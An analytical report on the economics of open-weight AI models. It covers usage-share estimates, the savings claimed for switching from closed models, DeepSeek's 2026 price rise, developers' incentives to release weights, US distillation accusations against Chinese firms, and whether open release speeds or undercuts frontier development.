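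Menlo is an investor in Anthropic and therefore gains if buyers believe that closed models dominate. But it also has a stake in OpenRouter, and it reported that open models were growing faster than closed ones, so its interest doesn't obviously explain the result. A bigger worry is that the 400 managers may not have reported their companies' use accurately, since many respondents to VentureBeat's survey didn't know which of their models were open.

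Menlo's survey also suggests that modifying models is still unusual, despite the huge number of derivatives on Hugging Face. It found that 10% of AI developers train a model further, up from 6% in 2025, and 91% of the developers who do rely on an outside partner. Qwen, which dominates both downloads and derivatives, accounts for only 3% of the surveyed companies' spending on open models.

### How all these figures can be true

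Suppose a company uses one million Claude tokens to plan a software project and nine million DeepSeek tokens to search old code and run tests. In a survey, the company would count as a user of both models. Measured by tokens, 90% of its usage would be of an open model. If another company hosts DeepSeek, the project adds nothing to download counts.

Those who use both open and closed models rarely use them equally. Demirer and colleagues found that most firms with several models sent more than 90% of their tokens to one. SlashData's 79% includes developers who use only Qwen as well as those who tried it on one small task and send everything else to GPT.

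The token counts are the easiest to compare with each other, and they differ mainly in whose tokens they cover.

| Source | Whose tokens | Open models' share |
|---|---|---|
| Nagle and Yue | OpenRouter's users | 21% on average, May to September 2025 |
| SnipVote | OpenRouter's users | 71.7% in November 2026, up from 26.8% a year earlier |
| Vercel and Kitson | Vercel's customers | 11% in April 2026, 56% in August |
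| Blake, on Databricks | Organisations using Databricks' gateway | 7.3% in July 2026, 30.9% in November |
| 凤凰网, on Menlo | American enterprises | 19% in 2026, up from 11% in 2025 |

Open models' share is highest where switching is easiest and the customers are youngest. Menlo's and Databricks' figures are the most relevant to ordinary businesses, and they give an estimate of between a fifth and a third. Menlo surveyed companies in September and Databricks' latest figure is from November, so some of the difference between them may be due to growth.

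OpenRouter is too small to affect open models' overall share much. Menlo estimates that open models handled 2,900 trillion tokens in September. If that was 19% of the total, the whole market used about 15,000 trillion tokens that month. OpenRouter was handling about 10 trillion a day in August, or roughly 2% of the market. If 72% of those tokens went to open models, OpenRouter would add 1.4 percentage points to their overall share. If open models handled 10% of the tokens outside OpenRouter, their overall share would be 11%, and if they handled 30%, it would be 31%.

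In its July announcement, Mozilla said that open models power "roughly a third of real-world AI usage". The figure comes from OpenRouter's traffic, which is too narrow to support that claim. None of these token counts includes subscription chats with ChatGPT or Claude, and adding them would lower the open share. The counts also leave out models that people run on their own computers, which would raise the share if included.

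### What cloud companies could publish

Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell both open and closed models to the large companies that OpenRouter mostly misses. Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*, calls existing measurements "incredibly imprecise" and says he has not seen Amazon's Bedrock or Microsoft's Azure break down use by type of model. For now, he relies on OpenRouter and on Baseten, Fireworks and Together AI, three start-ups that host open models. The start-ups' growth shows that demand for open models is rising, but not how fast closed models are growing in the same period.

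The three cloud companies could settle much of the question by publishing monthly token totals for each model they host. They would need to separate paid use from free use, and new text from text that an agent is sending again. They should also report how many customers use each model, so that readers can tell whether a rise in tokens is a general trend or comes from a few very heavy users. They could do all this without naming customers, and Microsoft has already let Demirer and colleagues study Azure use firm by firm.

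OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would have to add the tokens they sell directly, since a total from the clouds alone would leave out much of the closed market. Somebody would also have to remove duplicates, because a request that OpenRouter passes to Azure appears in both companies' records. The surge on Databricks would reflect the whole market if open models still had 30% or more of the combined total, but would mostly reflect customers who like to switch if the share were 10%.

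Companies that rent chips and run an open model themselves would still be missing. The cloud company bills them by the hour and doesn't count their tokens, so anyone surveying usage would have to ask them for their own records.

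## What open models are worth, and who gets the money

Open models account for a much smaller share of spending than of tokens. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) reports that in June 2026 they accounted for 29% of the tokens on Vercel's gateway but less than 4% of the spending. Anthropic's models accounted for 32% of the tokens and 61% of the spending.

Nagle and Yue estimate that open models were saving their users $350 million a year in 2025, and that the savings could have reached $48 billion if everyone had used open models wherever they looked both cheaper and better.

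### A fifth of the tokens, a twenty-fifth of the revenue

Nagle and Yue collected daily prices and token counts for the models on OpenRouter from May to September 2025. Open models had 20.7% of the tokens and 4.2% of the revenue. Weighted by use, the average price per token was about six times as high for closed models as for open ones.

That price difference is enough to explain the revenue gap. If an open token costs 1 unit and a closed token costs 6, open models bring in 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 units and closed models bring in 0.8 × 6 = 4.8, or 96% of the total.

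In one week in September, OpenRouter's customers spent $2.7 million on Anthropic's models and $76,000 on DeepSeek's, the most for any open model family. DeepSeek itself received only part of the $76,000, because other companies also host its models.

Sixteen companies were selling DeepSeek-V3 on OpenRouter at the time. Anthropic and its cloud partners sold Claude Sonnet 4, all at the same price. Open models with more hosts tended to be cheaper, but the correlation is weak (−0.23), and some of it may only reflect that small models are cheap to run and easy to host.

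### The simulated switch

Open models had a fifth of the tokens, far less than you would expect if buyers chose only by price and benchmark scores. Nagle and Yue ran a regression that held price and benchmark scores constant and found that open models had 63% to 88% fewer tokens than closed ones. They present this as a correlation and don't claim that openness itself puts buyers off.

To put a dollar value on the pattern, they call a closed model "dominated" if an open one costs less and scores higher. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3 235B beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on science questions (75% to 67%) and on coding problems (52% to 46%). Qwen3 cost $0.18 per million tokens and GPT-4.1 cost $2.00, yet people used GPT-4.1 far more.

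They then simulated users switching to open models. For each closed model, in each week from June to August 2025, they looked for an open model that dominated it and moved all of the closed model's tokens there. Closed models with no such alternative kept their tokens. When several open models qualified, they chose the one with the highest score, the lowest price, or the best ratio of score to price. They tested each of these three rules on four benchmarks, for twelve runs in all.

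On average, 92% of closed models had a cheaper and better open rival, and these models carried 79% of closed tokens. The switch cut the average price from $1.72 to $0.50 per million tokens and raised scores by 14%. Customers had been spending at a rate of $182 million a year on OpenRouter, and would have saved $104 million to $146 million of it. (Those figures assume savings of 57% to 80%, although one of the twelve runs reached 85%.)

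Some of these replacements were better only in a narrow sense or by a small margin. An open model had to beat the model it replaced on only one benchmark at a time, so one that counted as better in the coding comparison could be worse at science. When the rule was to take the cheapest qualifying model, the average LMArena rating rose by only 11 points, which is equivalent to people preferring the new answer about 52% of the time. An equally good model at a quarter of the price would still be a good deal for the buyer, provided the benchmark measures what the buyer needs.

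### From OpenRouter to the whole market

OpenRouter carried about 1% of the market, so Nagle and Yue needed an estimate of the rest. They made three.

| Starting point | OpenRouter's share of it | Whole market in 2025 | Possible savings per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures' estimate of API spending | 1.06% | $35.1 billion | $20.1–28.1 billion |
| Google's published token count | 0.43% | $42.7 billion | $24.5–34.2 billion |
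| Estimated revenue from OpenAI's API | 0.30% | $60.4 billion | $34.7–48.3 billion |

They prefer the version based on Menlo's estimate because that estimate comes from a survey of actual API spending. Applying the median saving of 70.6% to $35.1 billion gives $24.8 billion, the number most people quote.

The $35.1 billion is itself a forecast. Menlo Ventures (2025) had reported that spending on model APIs more than doubled, from $3.5 billion to $8.4 billion. Nagle and Yue read these numbers as the totals for 2024 and for the first half of 2025, and fitted an exponential curve to them:

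f(t) = 0.896 × e^(2.304t), in billions of dollars a year, with t in years from the start of 2024.

On this curve, spending grows about tenfold every year, since e^2.304 is about 10. Spending in the second half of 2025 is therefore $26.7 billion, more than three times the first-half total. Nagle and Yue show in an appendix that a straight line fits the same two numbers and gives $21.2 billion for the year, which would make the savings $15 billion.

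They could also have treated Menlo's figure like the other two, by dividing OpenRouter's yearly revenue by its market share. That gives a market of about $17 billion ($182 million / 1.06%) and savings of $12 billion.

The evidence on the size of the market fits $12 billion to $15 billion better than $24.8 billion. Menlo Ventures' own later report, *State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, put all corporate spending on generative AI in 2025 at $37 billion, including $19 billion for applications. That leaves $18 billion for model APIs, training and infrastructure combined, about half of what Nagle and Yue assumed for APIs alone. Actual spending could be higher, because Menlo Ventures excludes models served by clouds and by inference providers such as Fireworks.

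All of these figures depend on the rest of the market resembling OpenRouter. Nagle and Yue call this "a very strong assumption" but think it makes their estimate conservative, since OpenRouter attracts people who are willing to try open models. Other buyers probably do use fewer open models, but they may also have better reasons not to switch, in which case less of the possible saving is achievable.

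### Reasons to pay six times as much

Nagle and Yue interpret the $24.8 billion more carefully than most people who cite them. They describe it as the implicit value that buyers place on everything other than price and benchmark scores, not as money wasted, and they can't tell how much of it reflects good sense and how much reflects habit.

Some of it is probably quality that benchmarks miss. Nagle and Yue mention safety, style and made-up facts. Evidence from 2026 strengthens the point, because open models that nearly matched closed ones on well-known public tests fell well behind on CAISI's private test of rewriting programs. A company whose work looks more like the private test may be right to ignore the public scores.

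Switching models also costs money, because teams tailor their instructions to one model and have to redo and retest that work for another. Eastwood's *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* reports that Nagle acknowledges the estimate leaves these costs out. In Menlo's 2025 survey, summarised in National Law Review's *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI*, only 11% of teams had changed provider in the past year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same provider.

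Large suppliers also accept legal responsibility in a way that a small host might not. Other worries are mistaken. Nagle told Eastwood that some companies think using an open model makes their data public, when they can run the model on their own servers and send nothing out.

The simulation also replaces each closed token with one open token, but models need different numbers of tokens to do the same job. If an open model costs a sixth as much per token but uses three times as many tokens, it saves half rather than five-sixths. The savings per task vary widely with the models compared. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* reports that DeepSeek's V4-Flash costs well under half as much per task as closed models of nearly equal ability. 金融界's *DeepSeek公告：API服务将大幅涨价* (2026) cites Artificial Analysis's finding that a version of DeepSeek's flagship cost less than a hundredth as much as Claude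 Fable 5 to run through a benchmark.

Neither figure includes the time people spend checking the results. If an engineer costs $90 an hour, four extra minutes of checking cost $6. Anthropic charges $50 per million output tokens for Fable 5, so $6 buys 120,000 tokens, enough for many tasks. Paying for the more reliable model can therefore make sense even when the cheaper one usually succeeds.

Nagle and Yue note that some buyers could also save by switching to a newer, cheaper closed model, so not all of the saving depends on openness. Most of what buyers save is revenue that sellers lose, so society gains less than buyers do.

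### What open models already save

Nagle and Yue also considered the reverse case, in which open models disappeared and their users had to buy the cheapest closed model that was at least as good. Total market spending would have risen by 1% to 3.5%, or $350 million to $1.23 billion a year. This is far less than the possible savings, partly because few tokens went to open models and partly because some closed models, such as Google's Gemini Flash Lite series, were also cheap.

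The reverse test almost certainly understates what open models were worth. It leaves closed models' prices unchanged, although Nagle and Yue think competition from open models probably holds those prices down. It also leaves out models that people run on their own machines and models that customers have fine-tuned. The fine-tuned group may be large. Constellation Research reports that Fireworks serves more than 40 trillion tokens a day, and the company says over 95% of them come from models specialised on customers' data.

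Open models' share of OpenRouter's tokens has since risen from a fifth to 69.1%, according to Tunguz's 2026 snapshot. Habits seldom change so fast, so habit alone is a less convincing explanation for the low share in 2025. OpenRouter's users seem to have switched once open models became good enough for their work, which suggests that the open models of 2025 often weren't. Lower awareness in 2025 could also explain part of the change.

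The increase doesn't mean that buyers have collected most of the $24.8 billion. On Vercel's gateway, total tokens grew 29% in June and total spending grew 27%, while the price per token of the best closed models rose about 12%. If customers had mainly been moving existing work to open models, their spending should have fallen. Much of the new use of open models therefore looks like extra work that people would not have paid closed-model prices for. Nagle and Yue's two tests exclude the value of this work because both hold usage fixed.

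The price difference on Vercel was also wider than in Nagle and Yue's data. Open models handled 29% of Vercel's tokens but received about 4% of spending, so they cost roughly a tenth as much per token as closed models. At that ratio, even the 69.1% share of tokens that open models had in Tunguz's snapshot would bring in only about 18% of the revenue.

### The effect on whole economies

Meta and the Linux Foundation have published much larger numbers, but most of them are projections. The foundation's 2025 study, which Meta commissioned, also contains survey findings. Meta's *New Study Shows Open Source AI Is Catalyst for Economic Growth* (2025) reports that 89% of organisations that use AI use open-source AI in some form, and that smaller businesses adopt it at a higher rate than large ones. Two-thirds of the organisations surveyed believe it is cheaper to deploy than closed AI, and nearly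 half of those give savings as a reason for choosing it.

Unlike the adoption figure, which reports what organisations do, the cost figure records only what they believe, and the study did not check it against anyone's bills. "In some form" is also a loose standard, which a company could meet with one small experiment. ITPro's *Meta faces new ‘open washing’ accusations with AI whitepaper* reports that Amanda Brock, head of OpenUK, criticised Meta and the study for not acknowledging that Meta's Llama models fall short of the definition of open source.

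A second report by Meta and the foundation looks ahead to 2038. According to Tech Edition's *APEC economies turn to open source AI for sustainable growth* (2025), it projects that open-source AI could bring $3.8 trillion in productivity gains to the Asia-Pacific economies in APEC. No one can check a forecast that far ahead. To credit the gain to open models, one would also have to subtract what closed models would have delivered on their own.

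Nobody appears to have published a direct estimate of what open models add to a country's output. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) found few studies of open models' economic effects and turned to related fields. One study they cite projects that open-source software will add about 2.2% to national output worldwide in the long run. That figure can't be applied directly to open models, because it reflects decades of people building on shared code, and model weights are harder to improve together.

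Savings would not show up clearly in national accounts either. When a company switches from a closed model costing $1 million to an open one costing $150,000, its contribution to output rises by $850,000, but the closed developer's falls by about the same amount. If both are in the same country, national output grows only when the company uses the money productively or when cheap models make new work worthwhile.

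### Falling prices, and DeepSeek's increase

Mozilla calculates that the list price of the cheapest model as good as GPT-4 fell about sixtyfold in 45 months, equivalent to halving about every seven and a half months.

AI bills didn't necessarily fall, because the calculation holds quality fixed, while most buyers change the quality of the models they use. Vercel's customers paid almost 20% more per token in May 2026 than in April, as they spent more of their money on expensive models. Prices within each model family also changed little during Nagle and Yue's study. Most of the decline came from developers releasing new models that could do the same work for less. Better chips, more efficient software and competition from open models all contributed, but nobody has separated their effects.

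According to Mozilla, in August 2026 DeepSeek became the first major developer of open models to raise its list prices. The new prices below, which took effect on August 16, are from *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times* (Rai, 2026), and the launch prices are from Apidog.

| Price per million output tokens | At launch | Just before the rise | Off-peak, from August 16 | Peak, from August 16 |
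|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash | $0.28 | $0.28 | $0.66 | $1.32 |
| V4-Pro | $3.48 | $0.87 | $1.98 | $3.96 |

For V4-Pro, the price increase mostly reversed an earlier cut. Zieminski's *DeepSeek V4 pricing, verified* records that DeepSeek lowered the price by 75% on May 22 and called the cut permanent. V4-Flash had never cost so much, but it had also just improved. 金融界 reports that a version DeepSeek opened to the public on July 31 scored 25.2 on one test of agents, close to the 25.7 of Anthropic's Opus 4.8.

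CloudBase's *Notice on DeepSeek-V4 Series Model Price Adjustment* lists peak hours as 9:00 to 12:00 and 14:00 to 18:00 Beijing time. A customer who uses V4-Flash evenly around the clock therefore pays about three times the old price for output. Americans working normal office hours avoid peak hours.

DeepSeek said it wanted "to allocate resources more reasonably", which suggests it was short of computing power at busy times. It was also raising money and preparing to list its shares, so Rai expects that its founder will have to consider investors' wishes for the first time.

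Customers who object to DeepSeek's new prices can switch to another host, and at least one was already charging less before the increase. Doubleword's price list from that time, *DeepSeek V4 Flash*, lists the model at $0.09 per million input tokens and $0.18 per million output tokens. At those rates, a short question and answer costs less than a third of what it does at DeepSeek's new off-peak price.

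Agents are a harder case because they reread the same text many times. Hosts store already processed text in a cache and charge much less to reuse it. APIYI's *DeepSeek Raises Prices* notes that DeepSeek's price for cached input rose the most, about twelvefold for V4-Pro at peak times, though it is still low.

Suppose an agent rereads 10 million tokens from the cache, takes in 500,000 new ones and writes 100,000. With V4-Flash, this would cost about $0.25 from DeepSeek off-peak, $0.50 at peak times and $0.26 from Doubleword. But Doubleword warns that its capacity for immediate answers is limited, and a host that is short of chips can't take many of DeepSeek's customers, however low its price. So competition limits what DeepSeek can charge, but more tightly for simple requests than for agents, which now account for most of the tokens on OpenRouter.

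### Who gets paid when the model is free

OpenRouter adds a fee (5.5% in November 2025) when a company buys tokens from an open model through its marketplace. The rest of the money goes to the host, which spends much of it on chips, electricity and rented data centres. The model's developer gets nothing unless it is also the host. Constellation Research points out that an American provider may be serving a Chinese model on American chips, so the money may not go to the country that built the model.

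Chip makers and cloud companies are in the safest position because they get paid whichever models people use. Nagle and Yue cite an estimate that companies would invest $520 billion in AI infrastructure in 2025. That is about fifteen times their own estimate of the market for model APIs, although the same equipment also trains models and runs chatbots.

Inference providers are growing fast. Together AI told Constellation Research that its monthly traffic had risen in nine months from about 30 billion tokens to more than 400 trillion. But these providers all sell the same models, so their customers tend to get most of the benefit when efficiency improves. Fireworks' specialised models may be more profitable, since customers can't buy the same product elsewhere.

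Application makers probably have the most to gain. They received $19 billion of the $37 billion Menlo counted for 2025, and a cheaper model lowers their costs directly. A maker that charges a fixed monthly fee keeps the savings until a competitor cuts its price. Makers of consumer applications are already economising on models. On Vercel's gateway, consumer applications used 43% of the tokens but accounted for 26% of the spending, while work for businesses used 46% of the tokens and accounted for 60% of the spending.

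Developers that keep their weights private collect most of what buyers pay for models. The four largest American ones took 95% of the spending on Vercel in June. Developers of open models have to fund training some other way, and their reasons for giving the models away are mostly strategic.

### Data that would settle the value

The best evidence of how much open models save would come from an experiment. A company that uses a closed model could send a random half of its requests to a cheaper open one, without telling employees which model did the work. It would record every token, failed attempt and minute people spent on corrections. The saving would be the difference in total cost per finished task, minus the one-off cost of switching. A few hundred companies in different industries would have to take part, because the result for a call centre won't hold for a law firm.

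Gateways could learn something sooner from events that have already happened. DeepSeek's price increase shows what customers do when an open model suddenly costs about three times as much. If only a tenth of the tokens moved to other models, the customers who stayed must have valued the model at well above the old price or found switching too much trouble. In June, export controls forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 for more than two weeks, and its users had to switch to other models. OpenRouter and Vercel could publish how many of them chose an open model and how many stayed with it after July 1.

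Researchers would need accounts from the hosts to find out who gets the money, with revenue from open models listed separately and spending on chips and power included. Stripe is buying OpenRouter, so it will hold both usage and payment records for many of the companies that build on these models. It could then compare what a company pays for tokens with what customers pay for its application.

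## Whether open release speeds up or undercuts frontier development

Closed developers collect most of what buyers pay for models, and the money helps them train the next ones. Some fear that free models will shrink this income until fewer companies can afford to advance the frontier. Others think open release speeds up research because developers can build on each other's work. Some also worry that a leading developer with an open rival a few months behind may cut its safety work short to stay ahead.

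Open models clearly spread knowledge. There is little sign so far that they have reduced spending on frontier development, and almost no direct evidence on whether they make the leading developers move faster. All three effects could occur at the same time.

### Knowledge that spreads with the weights

Language-model researchers became more active on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, after Meta offered them its first Llama model on February 24, 2023. Habibi (2025), in *Open Sourcing GPTs*, compared about 6,400 of them with 4,800 programmers who worked on popular projects outside AI. The researchers' activity dipped in the week of the release, perhaps because they were trying out the model, and then climbed. Habibi estimates the increase at 40% to 140%, depending on the method and period.

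Llama may not explain the whole increase. OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, and Habibi found a smaller but still sizeable increase using only data from before that date. OpenAI also opened its GPT-3.5 API that March, and Nagle and Yue treat that release as the start of a wave of new applications. Habibi had no data on who used Llama and avoids strong claims about cause.

Specific techniques are easier to trace. In the summer of 2026, the American start-up Thinking Machines released an open model called Inkling and described how it was made. Inkling is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small networks, called experts. The company writes that this part of the design "largely follows DeepSeek-V3". Routers tend to overuse a few experts. The usual remedy is to penalise the model for this during training, which can interfere with its main learning task.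 DeepSeek's method instead raises or lowers each expert's score until the work is spread evenly, and Inkling uses the same approach.

Thinking Machines also used open models to produce training data. After training Inkling on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video, it fine-tuned the model on examples generated by open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Reinforcement learning followed, in which a model attempts tasks and is adjusted based on how well it did. The fine-tuning took a small fraction of the computing power, so Kimi K2.5 probably gave Inkling a quicker start rather than most of its ability. Thinking Machines doesn't report how well Inkling would have performed without Kimi K2.5.

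Open weights mattered more for providing training data than for sharing the model's design. DeepSeek could have described its router in a paper and kept the weights private. But OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to train competing models, so a new competitor can get training data much more easily from an open model.

Inkling is weak evidence that open release advances the frontier, because it is not a frontier model. It scored 29.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, while Claude Fable 5 scored 53.3%. Inkling does show that a newcomer can build a respectable model faster by using other companies' published work. Luong describes a similar effect in China, where developers that publish their methods help each other improve their models faster. Closed developers can read the same papers, but they keep their own designs private, so outsiders can't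 tell how much they have borrowed.

American companies also build products on Chinese open models, according to *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, July 2026). Nagle and Yue think such spillovers could be worth more than the savings they calculated from switching to cheaper models, but in November 2025 they knew of no one who had measured that value.

Some safety research also requires access to the weights. A researcher using a model through an API can see what it writes. With the weights, the researcher can also record what happens inside the network as it answers, switch parts of it off, or fine-tune it to test how easily its safeguards can be removed. Thinking Machines says it is studying how fine-tuning affects safety, and outsiders can now do the same with Inkling.

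In Anthropic's July statement, Amodei rejected the open letter's claim that open weights necessarily make it easier to develop safeguards. He has a point, because a closed developer's own staff can run all these experiments on stronger models. A safeguard that works on a closed model may also fail once anyone can modify the weights. But independent researchers can check such work only if they can examine a model, and most of them can examine only open ones.

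### Why a developer would share

A developer that gives its weights away pays for the training while its rivals share the benefit. In *Competing for the Future of AI*, Jamison and Yu (2026) tried to estimate how much the developer gets back and when.

Their model has two stages. A developer first decides how open to make its model, on a scale from 0 to 1. Other companies and programmers then choose which model to build on, according to its quality, openness and cost. Their fine-tuning recipes, bug reports and data help the developer improve its next model:

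q′ = ρq + θE + (an effect of model size) + chance,

where q is the quality of the current model, q′ the quality of the next one, and E the number of developers building on the current one. ρ measures how much quality carries over, and θ how much each outside developer adds.

Being more open also has a cost, because it helps competitors imitate the model. A developer that weighs all this correctly will open up until the cost of a little more openness equals the benefit:

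marginal cost = short-term benefit + long-term benefit.

The short-term benefit comes from having more users, some of whom may buy related services such as hosting. The long-term benefit is a better next model.

Jamison and Yu studied 95 open models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI, using monthly Hugging Face data from July 2023 to October 2025. They scored each model's openness on its weights, licence, training data, documentation, and how easily others could fine-tune and run it. They found that short-term benefits covered less than half the cost of openness, and concluded that developers must be counting on long-term gains.

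Having 100 more outside developers was associated with a 0.05 increase in the next model's quality, a large gain on a scale where the median model scored 0.17. But this estimate is based on only 62 pairs of successive models and is statistically weak. Of four major developers, only Alibaba had a clear short-term return, which makes sense because it sells cloud hosting for its own Qwen models.

The "less than half" figure is less certain than it sounds. Nobody can observe what openness costs a developer, so Jamison and Yu assumed a short-term payoff of 2.5 units per user and worked out what costs would explain the developers' choices. They then used those costs to estimate the payoff again and got 0.03, about an eightieth of what they had assumed. When they started from 1 instead of 2.5, the main cost parameter fell from 105 to 0.0016. They report that long-term benefits were still larger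 whichever value they started from. But they acknowledge that their long-term measure is almost a rescaled version of the short-term one, which makes the two benefits hard to separate.

All 95 models in the sample have public weights, so their openness scores differ only on the other five items. Jamison and Yu can therefore estimate what a developer gains from a looser licence or better documentation, but they cannot directly estimate what it gains from publishing weights instead of selling access.

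Their conclusion is still plausible, and it agrees with Lambert's view that few companies have a direct financial reason to build open models. If it is right, open developers treat each release as an investment, and some will stop when they no longer expect a return. Developers with a big lead have the least reason to share. Habibi found, across 86 models, that developers were 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to release a model openly for every 10 points by which it beat the best open model on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Open release has therefore mostly spread abilities that closed developers already had.

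### Free models and the return on frontier spending

Suppose a company spends $2 billion training a model and then earns $500 million a month from it, after running costs, until an open model matches it. The company makes a profit of $1 billion if that takes six months but loses $500 million if it takes three, so it would not train the model if it expected to be matched that quickly.

The example is too pessimistic, because customers don't all leave as soon as an open model catches up. Some have built the closed model into their work, and others need abilities that benchmarks don't capture. The company can also respond to a shorter lead by spending less, because each model earns less, or by spending more, because it needs a better model sooner.

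Habibi's theoretical model suggests that the effect of open release on frontier development depends on company size. In it, a company looks at the best open model and decides whether to build a better one. Building one can be profitable for small and large companies alike if the open model is mediocre, but only large companies are likely to try to beat a good one, because they can use a small improvement in many of their own products. Good open models would then reduce the number of companies at the frontier without stopping progress there. Only a handful of rich companies do build frontier models, but the cost of training could explain that even without open models.

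Companies that build applications also have to invest, and *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows how forced openness could discourage them. In the paper's theoretical model, an established developer sells an AI model to a company that adapts it for users. The more the company works with the AI model, the more it learns about it and the less it wants to switch. The developer may therefore charge a low price at first to keep the customer later. Publishing everything about the AI model makes it easier to adapt, but can do the same for a competitor's. If the government requires full openness, the developer may expect to lose the customer anyway and raise its price while it can. The customer would then invest less in adapting the AI model.

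This "openness trap" can disappear if what the company learned is also useful with other models. Xu and colleagues also hold the quality of the underlying models fixed, so their result doesn't show whether developers would spend less on training. It is a reason to be careful about compulsory openness, not an argument against releasing weights voluntarily.

Closed developers' sales are stronger than we would expect if open models were already cutting off frontier investment. Investors panicked when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, yet Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter of 2026, even though the best open models were only a few months behind the frontier. Tunguz, a venture capitalist, calculates that the median leading open model in July 2026 cost only about 15% less than OpenAI's GPT-5.2, although DeepSeek's cheapest model cost about 90% less. He argues that competition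 tends to speed up innovation, citing OpenAI's halving of its inference costs and Moonshot's new architecture for attention, the part of a model that relates tokens to each other.

None of this rules out a harmful effect. Without open models, closed developers might have earned and invested even more. Investors are also paying for profits they expect years from now, so current revenue is a poor guide to what they would do if they came to believe that no lead could last.

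### Distillation and the accusations against Chinese companies

To distill a strong "teacher" model, developers send it many questions, keep the best answers, and train a weaker "student" model on them. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples. Developers can reuse a teacher's answers as often as they like, so the teacher has to solve each hard problem only once.

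Chinese companies have faced accusations since at least DeepSeek's rise. According to Just Security, Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly connected to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API in 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic accused several Chinese companies in early 2026, and the White House made its own accusation in April.

The most detailed official version of the accusation came on September 8, 2026, in a joint advisory from the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA. According to CyberScoop, the advisory names six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies say these companies sent millions of requests to American models and that distillation is the core of their strategy, "not merely a supplement". *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026) reports that the agencies also accuse the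 companies of using many different routes to get unauthorized access and of sharing premium subscriptions among teams of developers. The agencies believe the Chinese government probably knew.

China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded and credited the country's progress to its own technology. The Commerce Ministry defended distillation as a common and neutral technique that American companies also use, according to Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state newspaper Global Times. The Commerce Ministry also threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies.

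The Commerce Ministry is right that distillation is common, and it isn't illegal. But the agencies also complain about how the companies got access, which a general defence of the technique doesn't address. Chinese officials had been more accommodating in private. A US official told Reuters that at talks in Chengdu in July they said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no firm commitments.

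### How much of the catch-up distillation explains

A US official familiar with the Chengdu talks told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed and described it as one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three are anonymous, and none offered a measurement.

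Kyle Chan, who testified to the House committee on China in April 2026, also thinks distillation explains only part of the progress. He said that it can improve a model only to a limited extent, and that Chinese developers have published real innovations that American researchers recognise. DeepSeek's router supports his view. Thinking Machines thought its design good enough to adopt, and DeepSeek could not have distilled that design from a closed model, because a model's answers don't reveal how its developer designed or trained it.

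The amount of distilled data is a poor guide to its importance. The advisory mentions billions of tokens, far fewer than the 45 trillion that Thinking Machines used to train Inkling. But developers use distilled answers late in training, when a few thousand good examples can change how a model behaves. Distillation could therefore matter a great deal for skills such as coding while adding little to a model's general knowledge.

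Amodei thinks distillation can bring China to within a few months of the American frontier but not past it. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, doubts the gains will last. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) quotes him arguing that American companies are getting better at detecting and blocking distillation.

Distillation is not an effect of open release. It depends on access to the answers of the model being distilled, and in these cases those models are closed. A Chinese company could distill Claude and keep the resulting model private, and a ban on open weights would not prevent that.

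Open release gives people doing distillation a good model to start from, as Qwen did for the researchers in Shanghai. It also spreads the results to other models. If the accusations against Moonshot are right, some of what Inkling learned from Kimi K2.5 may have originally come from an American closed model. Closed developers lose more money to distillation when the copy is openly released, because they lose sales both to the company that copied them and to every host that offers the copy.

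### Close followers and proposals to slow down

If a new model is most profitable before open rivals match it, a shorter lead gives its developer a reason to release the next one sooner. The release dates are consistent with this. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 five weeks after Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, and both Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were out within two weeks of Kimi K3.1 Pro's release.

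But developers spend months training a model, so an open rival could have changed the timing of these releases more easily than the work behind them. The leaders were also racing each other. Tunguz describes a whole industry rushing to catch up with Fable, a closed model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would probably feel much of the same pressure without any open rivals. A leader can also sometimes resist the pressure, as Anthropic did when it held Claude Mythos Preview back from general sale while open models were gaining on it.

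Open models affect frontier development mainly by adding competitors. Three closed companies might agree to slow down, but an agreement covering everyone who can build on published weights and methods is harder to reach.

Many employees of the leading AI companies want to slow down. Willison reports that 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, on July 28. They were worried about competitive pressure and asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Amodei signed the letter, and in the autumn he proposed speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

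One objection to a slowdown by the leading developers is that open developers would catch up. Suppose open developers are three months behind and keep working at full speed while the leaders slow to half speed. The open developers would gain half a month of progress every month, draw level after six months, and take the lead if they kept going.

How serious this is depends on why the followers are close. A developer that relies on distillation needs a stronger model to learn from, so it slows down soon after the leaders do. The researchers in Shanghai warned that relying too much on distillation would leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. A developer that makes its own advances can carry on past the leader. If distillation is the main reason China is close behind, then China is less likely to race ahead during an American slowdown. But it would still draw level, and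 its models might then be good enough to automate much of its research without a stronger model to learn from.

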